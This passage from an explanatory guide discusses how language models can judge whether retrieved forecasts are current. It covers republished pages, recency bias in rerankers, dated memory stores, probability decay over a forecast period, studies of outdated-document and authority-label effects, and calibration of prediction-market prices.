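| All four kinds of misleading page, web addresses visible | 43.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% |
| All four kinds of misleading page, web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% | 28.6% |

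Outdated pages alone lowered each model's score by only six or seven points. Scores fell most when the researchers added republished and fabricated pages, which they had made themselves. An ordinary search for an IMF forecast probably returns fewer of these, so the third row may be closer to everyday use. Adding off-question pages lowered GPT-5.4 mini's score by a further 9 points, but there were so few questions that the true effect could be from about 1 to 17 points.

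A website could easily republish an old forecast under a new date. Suppose a finance site reposts its July article on 1 December with the text unchanged: "The IMF expects the world economy to grow 3.0% this year and 3.4% next year." The article is now the newest page in the search results, seven weeks newer than the IMF's October release. A model that chose the newest page would pass on a superseded forecast. If it checked the figures against the IMF's releases, it would find that they came from the July release.

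A newer page can also quote a forecast correctly and still give the wrong answer. Suppose a user asks in late August for the IMF's forecast of world growth in 2026. The right answer is 3.0%, from the forecast issued on 8 July. The search also returns a newspaper column from 20 August that gives the IMF's figure as 2.4%. A model might conclude that the IMF had cut its forecast since July.

The IMF's full July text, *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026), gives both numbers in the same table. The headline 3.0% weights each country by what its income can buy at local prices, and the 2.4% weights each by its income converted at market exchange rates. The table also gives 2.9% for growth from the last quarter of 2025 to the last quarter of 2026. All three are forecasts of world growth in 2026, so the model has to match the definition as well as the year.

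Models rely heavily on labels such as a document's date and website name. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of correct and outdated documents without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. When they swapped the website names of correct documents with those of republished or fabricated ones, it fell by 23.6 points. It is reasonable to trust the website name when the site belongs to the forecaster, but a date on someone else's page shows only when that page was posted or edited.

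One remedy is to have the model judge each document's relevance and reliability before it answers. This raised GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6% when all four kinds of misleading page were present and the model could see the pages' web addresses. When the only misleading pages were outdated or off-question, accuracy was slightly lower with this step than without it. For forecasts, the model can check more specifically whether each page has the right forecaster, quantity and release.

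### How dates affect the order of search results

A preference for recent dates can also affect search results before the answering model reads them. Many search systems use a second model, called a reranker, to improve the order of the first batch of results. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether dates affect how these models rank passages. They had each model rank 100 passages for a query, then rank them again with an invented publication date added to each passage. The dates were one year apart, from 1926 for the passage originally ranked first to 2025 for the one ranked last.

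All seven models moved passages with recent dates upward. The average year of the top ten rose by 0.82 to 4.78 years, depending on the model and the set of queries. Each place in the ranking corresponded to one year, so in the largest shift the new top ten came, on average, from about five places further down the old list. Some passages moved much further, one by 95 places. In a separate test with pairs of equally relevant passages, giving the preferred passage an old date and the other a new one reversed the choice in up to 25% of cases on average.

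These numbers may overstate the preference for recent dates. The original top ten always received the ten oldest dates, so any reshuffling would have made it look newer, even if the model was just inconsistent and ignored the dates. The models Fang and colleagues tested are also old: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The larger ones generally shifted less.

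The closest evidence on newer models comes from German law. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus and DeepSeek v3.2 on questions about events that took place before a statute changed, so that the older version applied. With web search, the models were markedly biased toward the newer version. Performance improved substantially when the system worked out the date of the events and retrieved only the law in force at that time. The study tested final answers rather than ranking, so it doesn't replicate the earlier experiment, but it suggests that newer models still have the problem.

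Preferring recent documents usually helps with forecasts, since a newer release replaces an older one, but it does harm when the user asks about the past. For example, the answer to "What growth did the IMF expect for 2026 before the war in the Middle East?" is January's forecast of 3.3%, but a model that favored recent pages might give October's 3.1%. As with the German statutes, it is safer to search only releases from before the war and use the latest one.

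### Keeping old and new releases apart

A system that often answers questions about the same forecast can store each release with its dates instead of searching from scratch every time. Database designers have long recorded both the period in which a claim held and when the system stored it. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) traces this idea to work from 1985 and applies it to language model memory in a product called MemStrata.

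MemStrata breaks a simple claim into a subject, a relation and a value, such as "the service", "runs on port" and "8000". When a new claim has the same subject and relation but a different value, the system closes the old entry by giving it an end date and a link to its replacement. It keeps the old entry, which could later be used to answer questions about the past, but ordinary searches return only open entries.

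For a forecast, the period in which the claim held is when it was the forecaster's current view, not the year the forecast is about. Here is how a store might record the IMF's forecasts of world growth in 2026, with invented dates in the last column.

| Release | Growth in 2026 | Current from | Current until | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January Update | 3.3% | 19 January | 14 April | 20 January |
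| April edition | 3.1% | 14 April | 8 July | 17 April |
| July Update | 3.0% | 8 July | 13 October | 9 July |
| October edition | 3.1% | 13 October | (open) | 14 October |

The second time is useful for tracing mistakes. In this example, a user who asked on 15 April would have got 3.3%, although the IMF had published 3.1% the day before. The last column shows that the system did not record the April edition until the 17th. Without that column, someone checking the answer later might think the model had both figures and chose the wrong one.

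MemStrata's rule would need three changes to handle forecasts. First, the entry must specify the target year and how the figure is defined, as well as the forecaster. Otherwise the 3.4% for 2027 could replace the 3.1% for 2026, or the 2.4% at market exchange rates could replace the headline 3.0%.

The system should order releases by the date they were issued, not the date they arrived. MemStrata lets the latest arrival replace the earlier one, so a July article reposted on 1 December would replace an October forecast.

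The third change is that a forecast store should add a new entry for every release, even if the number stays the same. MemStrata treats a repeated value as a duplicate and doesn't open a new entry. The IMF projected 3.4% growth for 2027 in July and reaffirmed it in October, but MemStrata would still date the forecast to July.

Yadav's performance figures need some care because they come from the product's developer. When a model had to answer, it gave the old value in 15–40% of cases with ordinary retrieval and in 0–3% with MemStrata. But each of the four tests used a small language model and only 20–30 simple changes, such as a renamed function. The old and new statements also had no dates, so only their order of arrival showed which was newer, and ordinary retrieval did not use that order. A standard system that kept each document's publication date might have done much better. Yadav acknowledges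 that extracting claims from ordinary prose is harder than these tests.

Another of Yadav's results explains why a store needs explicit dates. Retrieval systems usually find text by measuring its similarity to the question. In 98 labeled pairs of statements, those that contradicted an earlier statement were, on average, slightly more similar to it than those that reworded it. The sample is small, but a contradiction can require very little change in wording. "The IMF projects growth of 3.0% in 2026" differs from the October version by a single digit, so a system can't use similarity scores to identify the current forecast.

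Such a store also cannot detect a release that nobody has loaded into it, so an open entry shows only that the store has no replacement. The model still needs to check the release calendar. By February, for example, the IMF's October forecast has probably been superseded, even if its entry is still open.

The store also cannot detect when events have made a forecast out of date. In the table, the January forecast of 3.3% remains current until 14 April, although the war had begun by early March. In its July forecast, the IMF assumed that the Strait of Hormuz, a major route for oil and gas, would begin to reopen in the middle of that month. According to ABC News, by October the IMF was assuming that shipments would resume by March. The store would have kept returning 3.0% as the current forecast between July and October, whatever happened in the strait.

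## Judging whether an old forecast still stands

The newest version of a forecast can still be out of date, because events may have moved on since the forecaster last looked. Once a model has found that version, it should ask four questions before passing it on:

1. Is the outcome known? If it is, the forecast is settled, and the model should give the outcome instead.
2. Has the forecaster revised the forecast? If so, it is superseded, and the model should use the new version.
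3. Has anything happened since the information date that the forecaster would have counted? If so, it is overtaken, and the model shouldn't present it as the current outlook.
4. How much of the forecast period is left? If some of it has passed without the event, the forecast may have run down, and the old probability may need correcting.

The order saves effort, since there is no point in correcting a probability for lost time if the event has already happened.

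On 5 December 2026, a model might relay the IMF's October forecast of 3.1% world growth for the year. The forecast isn't settled, because full-year figures will come out only in 2027, and it probably isn't superseded, because the next release is due in January. It could be overtaken, so the model should look for news about the Strait of Hormuz, where the IMF assumed that shipments would resume by March. If anything, the forecast is safer now than it was in October, because about eleven of the twelve months it covers have passed.

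### Checking for an outcome or a revision

A model should search for the event itself to learn whether the outcome is known. A search for the volcano's name and "erupts" returns reports of the eruption, if there was one, while a search for "chance of an eruption" mostly returns old forecasts.

The model then has to compare what happened with the exact wording of the forecast. The Metaculus FAQ gives the example of a question on whether Russia would order a general mobilization by 1 January 2023. Russia ordered a partial mobilization, which the question hadn't allowed for, and the question's definitions didn't match the usual meaning of "general mobilization", so Metaculus could not resolve it as yes or no. A model that had seen only the headline "Russia mobilizes" might have told the user that the general mobilization had happened.

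Wording also determines how early a forecast can be settled. "Will revenue pass $90 billion at any time in 2026?" is settled on the day revenue passes that amount. "What will revenue be at the end of 2026?" stays open until the end of the year, even if revenue reaches $100 billion in July.

An open question on a forecasting platform may still show a probability for something that has already happened. On Metaculus, if an event happens before a question's closing date, a moderator can later move the closing time back to before the outcome was clear.

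When a forecast has been revised, a model mainly needs to find the newer release, but a forecaster can also renew a forecast without changing it. Metaculus lets people "reaffirm" a prediction, which records the same probability again under a new date. If a forecaster gave 30% in March and reaffirmed it last week, the forecast is a week old. A forecast can also be superseded without the original page showing it. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel raised its expectations of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, so a model with only the summer answers has an outdated version of the panel's view.

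### When events overtake a forecast

To judge whether events have made a forecast out of date, the model can list what the forecast depended on, such as its stated assumptions and the latest data at the time, and check whether any of these have changed since the information date. The forecast probably already reflects news from before that date, even if it was published later. Newer news makes the forecast out of date if the forecaster would have given a clearly different number after hearing it. Estimating that number is a separate decision.

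An old forecast is easiest to judge when actual results have already passed it. Todd's review of AI forecasts includes several examples, all for the end of 2026.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Forecaster | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics | Todd | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
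| $90 billion in combined annualized revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd made the FrontierMath forecast in August 2025, as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, and was more optimistic than most. Within about four months, AI had passed the 32% that Todd expected it to reach in sixteen. A model that repeated this forecast in January 2026 would in effect have predicted that the best score would fall by the end of the year. That can't happen on a fixed test, so anyone could have rejected the forecast without waiting until December. The $90 billion revenue forecast wasn't strictly settled in July, because revenue can fall, but superforecasters who had known the July figure would surely have given a higher forecast.

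By Todd's count, AI experts forecast more accurately than superforecasters and the public, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. The scenario *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70–90% as fast as it described. But it predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year.

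A model shouldn't conclude from this that every AI forecast from 2025 is too low. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. One answer in a survey can be out of date while another still holds, so the model has to check the one the user asked about.

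Todd also chose some of the forecasts to score, and other forecasts did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers in one survey with the results at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, at 40% against an actual 40.7%. It was too low for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks (60% against 72.6%), and further off for the cybersecurity test Cybench (62% against 82%). A reader in late 2025 could not have told from the age of these forecasts which one would miss by 20 points.

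A forecast can also go out of date long before its target date. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved one the month before, and volunteer mathematicians certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. Less than two of the forecast's roughly 29 years had passed, so a model that considered only the time left would have treated the forecast as almost new.

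### How much of the period is left

A forecast can also become out of date when nothing happens. Suppose that on 5 March 2026 a volcanologist gave a volcano a 20% chance of erupting within a year. By 5 December, three quarters of that year have passed without an eruption.

Assume that the risk of an eruption was constant throughout the year. Each quarter then had the same chance of staying quiet. The chance of four quiet quarters in a row was 80%, so the chance of one quiet quarter is 0.8^0.25, or about 94.6%. The chance of an eruption in the last quarter is therefore 1 − 0.8^0.25, or about 5.4%. If *p* is the original probability and *f* is the fraction of the period left, the general formula is:

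new probability = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*f*

| Original probability | Three quarters left | Half left | One quarter left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.4% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| 50% | 40.5% | 29.3% | 15.9% |
| 80% | 70.1% | 55.3% | 33.1% |

If the original probability is small, a model can closely estimate the current one by multiplying the original by the fraction of time left. With a quarter of the time left, 20% becomes 5%. This method is badly wrong for large probabilities, turning 80% into 20%, well short of the correct 33.1%.

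The model also has to check whether the forecast gives the chance that an event will happen or the chance that it won't. If an analyst gave an 80% chance that a ceasefire would last a year, the event that could happen at any time is its collapse, which had a 20% chance. After nine months of peace, the chance of collapse before the year ends is down to 5.4%, so the chance that the ceasefire lasts the year has risen to 94.6%. A model that put 80% into the formula would wrongly report that chance as 33.1%.

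#### When the risk isn't constant

Many risks vary over time. Atlantic hurricanes come mostly between June and November, so a 20% chance of a hurricane hitting a city this year should still be about 20% on 1 April, although the formula gives 15.4%. By 5 December, the chance should be close to zero. Deals and new laws often arrive just before a deadline, so the formula lowers their probability too early.

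If the forecaster said how the probability was spread over the period, the model can use that spread instead of a constant rate. The updated chance is the probability placed on the time left, divided by the sum of that probability and the probability that the event doesn't happen in the period. Suppose the plumber who had an 80% chance of coming between eight and noon hasn't arrived by half past eleven. With a constant rate, the chance that he comes by noon is down to about 18%. But if half of the 80% was for the last half hour, because this plumber is usually late, the chance is 40 ÷ (40 + 20), or about 67%.

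A quiet period can also show that the risk was lower than it seemed. Suppose the volcanologist's 20% was an average of two possibilities that were equally likely in March: the volcano is dormant and won't erupt, or it is active and has a 40% chance of erupting within the year. Nine quiet months make the dormant case more likely, so the chance for the last quarter is about 4.9% instead of 5.4%. The difference is larger when the forecaster was less sure of the underlying risk.

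#### Events with a fixed date

The correction is wrong for an event that can happen only on a set day, because the passing of time alone doesn't change its odds. Suppose that in February two candidates in a November election have chances of 20% and 80%. When a quarter of the time is left, the formula would lower these to 5.4% and 33.1%, which add up to less than 40% even though one of the two has to win. Neither candidate could have won in the summer, so the fact that neither did is not evidence about who will win in November. Polls and scandals can still change the odds.

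Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, distinguish "time-varying" from "time-fixed" events. Wars, insolvencies and technological breakthroughs are time-varying, while next quarter's growth and tomorrow's rain are time-fixed. Some events are harder to place. A company's deputy could take over as chief executive or drop out of the running at any time, so a quiet spell doesn't clearly favor either outcome.

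Hoga and Lehmann's main finding is that forecasters have a reason to exaggerate the chance of an early event in their original probabilities. Platforms often score a forecast as soon as the event happens, and people tend to prefer a reward now to the same reward later. In Hoga and Lehmann's example, Alice leads Bob 1–0 in a best-of-three series. If the players are evenly matched, Alice has a 50% chance of winning the series in the second match and a 25% chance of winning it in the third, or 75% in all. Under a common scoring rule, a forecaster who values a reward after the second match 10% more than the same reward after the third does best by reporting a 76% chance that Alice wins the series. A forecaster who values the earlier reward twice as much does best by reporting 83%.

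Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence of this behavior in data from a forecasting tournament, and concluded that existing forecasts of such events probably overstate the chance that the events will happen early. If the volcanologist's 20% was too high for this reason, the 5.4% is too high as well. A model should therefore give the figure as "about 5%, if the risk was constant". This wording also shows the user that the figure is a calculation rather than the volcanologist's own estimate.

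### Whether models notice that a document no longer applies

A model may be able to do all of this and still repeat whatever document a search returns. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested how often one outdated document turns a right answer into a wrong one. They collected 317 cases in which official guidance had been reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. In one of the legal cases, the US Supreme Court in 2024 overruled its *Chevron* decision, which had required courts to defer to government agencies on unclear laws.

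Each case had a question with a current answer and a superseded one, and a document supporting each answer. The model first answered the questions without any document. It was then given the outdated document and asked again, but only for the questions it had answered correctly. The "poisoning" rate is the share of those correct answers that became wrong. This separates the harm done by the document from mistakes the model would have made anyway.

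When an outdated document appeared under a neutral heading that gave its year, with no instruction to trust it, it overturned 30% of the correct medical answers from a small Llama model and 37% from a small Qwen model. When the prompt told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the rates rose to 66% and 75%, partly because the models were obeying the prompt. The rates under the neutral heading are more relevant to ordinary search, but both models date from 2024 and the comparison used only 53 questions for Llama and 51 for Qwen.

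OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a newer and much stronger model, answered at least 92% of the questions correctly in every subject without a document, but one outdated document still overturned most of its medical answers.

| Subject | Correct without the document | Wrong after the outdated document |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 83 | 74 (89%) |
| Law | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Platform policy | 15 | 2 (13%) |
| Software | 18 | 2 (11%) |

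The samples outside medicine are too small to rank those subjects. Unlike outdated documents, current ones never turned a right answer wrong in the medical tests of six Qwen and Llama models, and they corrected 97–100% of wrong answers. So the models used documents well but were poor at judging which ones still applied.

#### Dates and expiry dates

Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether dates would help. They took 50 reversals for which an official source showed when the old guidance stopped applying. They gave each model the same old document twice, with the same question and the same two possible answers. Only the date of the question changed, from before the old guidance expired to after. A model that used the dates correctly would give the old answer first and the new one second.

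With dates alone, Qwen-72B made this switch in 6 of the 50 cases and Llama-70B in 7. If the prompt also stated when the guidance expired, Qwen-72B switched in all 50, whether this was in a sentence or a small table. Llama-70B switched in 47 cases with the sentence and all 50 with the table. Smaller models improved much less. The large models could compare two dates but rarely inferred from a document's age that its advice had expired.

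A model could also recognize that a document was outdated and still answer incorrectly from it. In a separate prompt, the small Llama model labeled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. When instructed to follow the outdated documents in answering questions, it still got 35 of 53 wrong. A system that asks a model whether a document is out of date, then has it answer separately, may therefore get an outdated answer even when the warning is correct.

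Ahmed and colleagues reordered search results before the model read them, using relevance, recency and any wording that marked a document as a replacement. This lowered poisoning by a modest 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but when they were wrong, the system never chose the current document.

#### What this means for forecasts

The study did not test forecasts, which are harder to judge in one respect. A medical body that changes its advice usually publishes the change, so people can look up when the old advice ended. Forecasts rarely state when they expire, and no one announces that later events have made them out of date. If models seldom infer an end date for official guidance, they will probably do no better with a survey that gives only a polling date.

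Large models used explicit end dates almost perfectly, so a system that retrieves forecasts could write one into each document before the model reads it. For the IMF's October forecast, the note might be "This forecast is current until the January 2027 release and assumes that shipments through the Strait of Hormuz resume by March." For the volcano, it might be "This forecast covers 5 March 2026 to 5 March 2027. The 20% applied to the full year and is too high if part of it has passed without an eruption."

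Such notes would cover target dates, scheduled releases and stated assumptions. They can't say when unexpected news will make a forecast out of date, so the model would still have to search for events. No one has tested whether a model would respond to "too high if part of the year has passed" as reliably as it did to a plain end date.

### How fast forecasts age

Forecasting platforms face a similar problem, because their participants make predictions at different times and many never update them. The platforms' solutions give some idea of how quickly a forecast loses value.

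Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a "Community Prediction", which is a weighted median of each person's latest forecast. It numbers these forecasts from the oldest (1) to the newest and gives forecast number *n* a weight proportional to e^√*n*. With 100 forecasters, the newest forecast counts about 8,100 times as much as the oldest. The newest ten hold about 43% of the total weight, and the oldest fifty hold less than 4%. According to Metaculus, when *N* people have already predicted, roughly √*N* people have to make or update a forecast to change the result substantially, or ten people when *N* is 100.

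The Community Prediction's formula counts forecasts rather than days. If nobody forecasts on a question for six months, the weights don't change, and the page can show a six-month-old prediction under today's date. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) identified one cause of outdated predictions. Users could earn points by copying the community's median on many questions, and those who did so seldom updated, which made the combined forecast slower to respond to news.

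Metaculus now partly addresses the problem of old forecasts by withdrawing them, by default, after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the user updates or reaffirms them. That is three days for a one-month question, about five weeks for a one-year question, and a year for a ten-year question. Withdrawals can move the Community Prediction even when there is no news. In an example from the FAQ, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, and when the one at 60% withdraws, the combined figure drops from 60% to 50%. A model should therefore check whether any forecasters changed their minds before telling a user that they have become more pessimistic.

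Other methods keep very different shares of old forecasts. Himmelstein, Budescu and Han (2023), in *The Wisdom of Timely Crowds*, expect forecasts to become more accurate as the outcome approaches, and examine how to balance using recent forecasts against keeping the crowd large enough. A few new forecasts may contain the latest news but also more individual error. According to the summary of that work by Hassoun, Powell and MacKay (2024) in *Kairosis*, one option is to reduce the weight of old forecasts exponentially, and another is to use only the most recent 20%. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) built its consensus from the most recent 72% of forecasts on each question, in a tournament with 303 questions and almost 700,000 forecasts. Its settings came from earlier work and were not tuned to that tournament, so neither 20% nor 72% is a general rule.

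Hassoun and colleagues explain that exponential discounting assumes events that invalidate old forecasts arrive independently and at a constant rate. Their own method starts with that assumption and sets the rate at one such event for every ten forecasts, so a forecast followed by ten newer ones has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of still being valid. They then look for sudden changes in the pattern of forecasts and reduce the weight of all forecasts made before them.

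One example of the method uses a Metaculus question about whether Donald Trump would still be president in 2019. Forecasts shifted upward in early August 2017. As of that October, the method gave forecasts made after the shift weights of 0.8 to 1 and earlier ones weights below 0.25. Across 650 Metaculus questions, the method outperformed standard ones. A model with one old forecast can't run this calculation, but it can apply the same reasoning. A two-month-old forecast made after the last major news may be better than a two-week-old one made just before it.

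None of these methods gives the number of days a forecast stays useful, but together they suggest considering how long the question runs and how often important news arrives. The geopolitical questions that Himmelstein and colleagues used ran for weeks or months, while some forecasts in their European Central Bank survey looked several years ahead. A month is a third of a three-month question about a ceasefire, so a model should be suspicious of a forecast that old. A three-year inflation forecast of the same age may hold up until the next quarterly round, barring a shock such as a war or a jump in oil prices. Weather forecasts and market prices go out of date within hours or minutes.

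A rule based on the length of the question doesn't suit AI forecasts. Under Metaculus's default of 10% of the question's length, the researchers' 2054 forecast would have counted as fresh for almost three years, but AI passed the milestone in under two. The August forecasts by Lifland and colleagues lasted less than three months. A model should therefore look for newer evidence if an AI forecast is more than a few weeks old, even if its target date is decades away.

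## Weighing experts, markets and agencies without false authority

Even a current, correctly copied forecast can seem more authoritative to the user than it is, usually because of the few words that introduce it. The table shows four common cases. The market example comes from Kalshi, an American prediction market, and the central bank is invented.

| What the source gave | Inflated version | Corrected version |
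|---|---|---|
| One person's view | "Experts expect human-level AI by 2030." | "In 2025 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave 2028–2030 for AI that matches people in all areas." |
| A survey median | "Experts agree that AI will outperform top professionals by 2050." | "In a spring 2026 survey, the median AI expert gave 2050, assuming it happens this century. Half gave earlier dates and half gave later ones." |
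| A market price | "France has a 59% chance of reaching the final." | "Before the semifinal, prices on Kalshi implied a 59% chance that France would reach the final." |
| An agency's scenario | "The central bank predicts a recession." | "The central bank expects growth of 1.2%. It also estimated that the economy would shrink by 0.5% if oil prices doubled." |

The first two inflated sentences claim an agreement that nobody measured. The third presents one estimate as a fact about the match. The fourth is the most misleading, because agencies often publish a scenario to show what would happen if things went badly, without expecting that they will.

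### What a source label does to a model

Models themselves also give too much weight to such labels. Five studies from 2026 tested this with questions that have a right answer, such as trivia and medical exams. None used forecasts, so their results apply to forecasts only by analogy.

Even a vague label of authority can make a language model abandon a correct answer. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave eight models trivia questions with and without a one-line note in which a "verified source" endorsed a wrong answer. In every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note overturned 45–88% of the answers that the model otherwise got right. In the five open models, a hedged note misled the models least, and a note with the word "verified" misled them most.

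Models also give more weight to higher-ranked sources, whether or not those sources are right. In *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026), 11 models answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. The researchers added a line such as "A [persona] thinks the answer is [X]", with four ranks of persona in each field. Without an endorsement, a small DeepSeek model answered 54% of one set of medical questions correctly. The model's accuracy fell by 2 percentage points when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer, but by 36 points when a board-certified physician did, and the physician's endorsement also made the model more confident overall. A physician who endorsed the right answer raised accuracy by 38 points. The researchers read the answers from the probabilities of the answer letters, which may have given the models little chance to reason.

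In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) told four language models that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer to a yes-or-no question. Without any advice, the models got 10–12% of the reading-comprehension questions wrong. This rose to 16.0% when nine other language models had endorsed the wrong answer and to 36.5% when nine experts had, so the other language models had little influence compared with the experts.

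*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models on 7,440 pairs of tables. Each pair disagreed about one detail of an invented person, place or product, so the models could not know the answer from training. The paper measured how far attributing the tables to different sources shifted each model's preference. The models generally favored government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals, whether named people or social media users. Models may also mistake repetition for support.

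Showing a social media user's table twice reversed that order. It shifted the models' preference by an average of 30 points, although the second copy came from the same user and added no evidence. Naming two users above a single copy shifted it by only 6 points, so the models responded much more to repeated text than to the number of people behind it. Telling them to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order.

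Forecasts often reach a model as several copies of the same report. For example, three news sites carried the same Associated Press report on the IMF's October forecast. A system that retrieves forecasts should remove such copies, or group them under the original source, before the model reads them.

### Trusting expertise and following a label

Trusting experts is reasonable. A model that gets barely half of a set of medical questions right should usually defer to a physician. Bajaj and Tiganj made the experts in their experiments right only half the time, without telling the models, but a real physician would be right far more often. Schuster and colleagues caution that no ranking of sources suits every context.

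Deference is harder to defend when the model already has the evidence. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) tested five models on 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. After a model answered, they told it that another assistant disagreed, without giving reasons. When they described that assistant as a specialist, accuracy fell in all five models, by 1.9 to 16.1 points.

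A model that is usually right can lose accuracy by changing its answers under pressure, even if it changes wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose it gets 90 of 100 answers right, then changes 10% of those right answers. It loses nine right answers, so it has to correct nine of its ten wrong ones to break even. In general, if *a* is the share of answers that were right at first, changing answers helps only when the model corrects wrong ones at more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times the rate at which it changes right ones, or nine times the rate at 90% accuracy.

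Tang and Lin also compared the specialist with an anonymous assistant who disagreed, which shows how much of the effect came from the label.

| Model | Effect of the label on changed answers | Effect of the label on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | +6.9 points | −5.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +5.2 | −3.8 |
| Mistral 7B | +5.0 | −0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.6 | +0.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.9 | +2.4 |

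The accuracy effects for Mistral and Claude are too small to distinguish from zero. For Claude and Gemini, the harm came from the contradiction itself, not from the specialist's title. These are older models, but a smaller test of newer ones gave mixed results too. GPT-5.6 Terra lost 8.8 points of accuracy when a specialist disagreed, while Claude Opus 4.8 rarely changed its answer.

One remedy was to tell the model to change its answer only if the excerpt supported the change. Across three models, this instruction cut the number of right answers that became wrong from 171 to 76. It helped less when the other assistant gave an argument, even a bad one.

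For forecasts, the same distinction depends on what else the model knows. If it has no other evidence about next year's inflation, relying on the central bank's projection is reasonable. But once AI companies' revenue had passed the superforecasters' year-end forecast in July, it was no longer reasonable to rely on that forecast just because superforecasters had made it. Most cases fall between these two, since the evidence rarely settles a question about the future. Models therefore have to rely more on trust in the source than they did in these experiments, and that trust needs a better basis than the source's title.

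### What should earn weight

The best basis for weighing a forecaster is a scored record on similar questions. Superforecasters earned their name in earlier contests, but by Todd's count AI experts did better on recent AI questions. The record also has to be real. Tang and Lin found that adding a track record to a specialist's description made all five models they tested more likely to give way to the specialist, although the record was only a phrase in the prompt. Adding "but they may be wrong" instead reduced the share of answers that Claude Sonnet 4 changed from 7.8% to 1.4%. A model that reads "award-winning forecaster" should look for the scores and the questions behind them.

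Good records of accuracy are scarce for surveys, and a single survey can be accurate on one question and poor on another, as the AI survey scored by Epoch AI was. Agencies vary too. The Congressional Budget Office publishes comparisons of its past economic forecasts with what happened, and these are more useful to a model than the label "official". Small revisions, like the IMF's in 2026, can't replace such a comparison, because a forecast can change little and still be wrong.

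A survey of 1,500 researchers gives a more reliable picture of what researchers think than a survey of 15, but all 1,500 could overlook the same thing. The model should give the number of respondents and, if possible, how widely they disagreed.

Incentives also affect forecasts. A company leader raising money gains from optimism, and someone answering an anonymous survey loses nothing by guessing. Traders lose money when they are wrong, which is the main argument for prediction markets, but this doesn't guarantee that any particular price is a good probability.

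### Reading a market price

Prediction market prices are not always reliable as probabilities, though a price of 70 cents seems to imply a 70% chance. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared prices with outcomes using 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. They matched fairly well for sports in the last two days before a contract closed, but less well elsewhere. On Kalshi, political contracts priced at 75 cents paid out about 89% of the time, while weather contracts at the same price paid out about 69% of the time.

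Le summarizes each group of contracts with a slope, *b*. Ignoring any general tilt toward "yes" or "no", the rule is:

actual odds = (odds implied by the price)^*b*

Prices match outcomes when *b* is 1 and are too close to 50% when it is above 1. For Kalshi's political contracts about a week before they closed, *b* was 1.83. A price of 70 cents implies odds of 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.33. Raising those odds to the power of 1.83 gives about 4.7, or a probability of about 83%.

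A model shouldn't report 83% as the market's forecast. Le estimates that about half the variation in the slopes is noise, and the next political contract may not behave like the average one. It is safer to give the price and mention that political prices have tended to be too cautious.

Very low prices are harder still to interpret. Bettors have long been found to overpay for unlikely outcomes, so a contract at 5 cents may have less than a 5% chance of paying out. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, looked for this bias in 588 million Polymarket trades. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3% if held to the end when every dollar was counted equally, though the margin of error includes zero. The loss was 6.3% when every contract was counted equally.

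The result reversed when the researchers grouped related contracts, such as those on each candidate in one election, and weighted each group equally. Purchases below 10 cents then gained 4.1%. Cheap sports contracts also made money on average, so a model has no general rule for correcting a 5-cent price.

Before passing on a price, the model should check three details of the market:

- *Trading volume.* Half of the Kalshi contracts in Le's data had 47 trades or fewer. At the other extreme, bets on the 2026 World Cup final passed $1.27 billion on Kalshi, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *World Cup final is already the biggest ever prediction market*. In a thin market, the last price may be days old or the work of one trader. Volume can also be fake, because some traders swap contracts among themselves to make a market look busy.
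- *Fees.* Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and the fee is 1 cent. A trader who thinks the chance is 60.5% would pay 61 cents for something worth 60.5, so the trader does nothing and the price stays where it is. Small gaps between two prices may therefore mean nothing.
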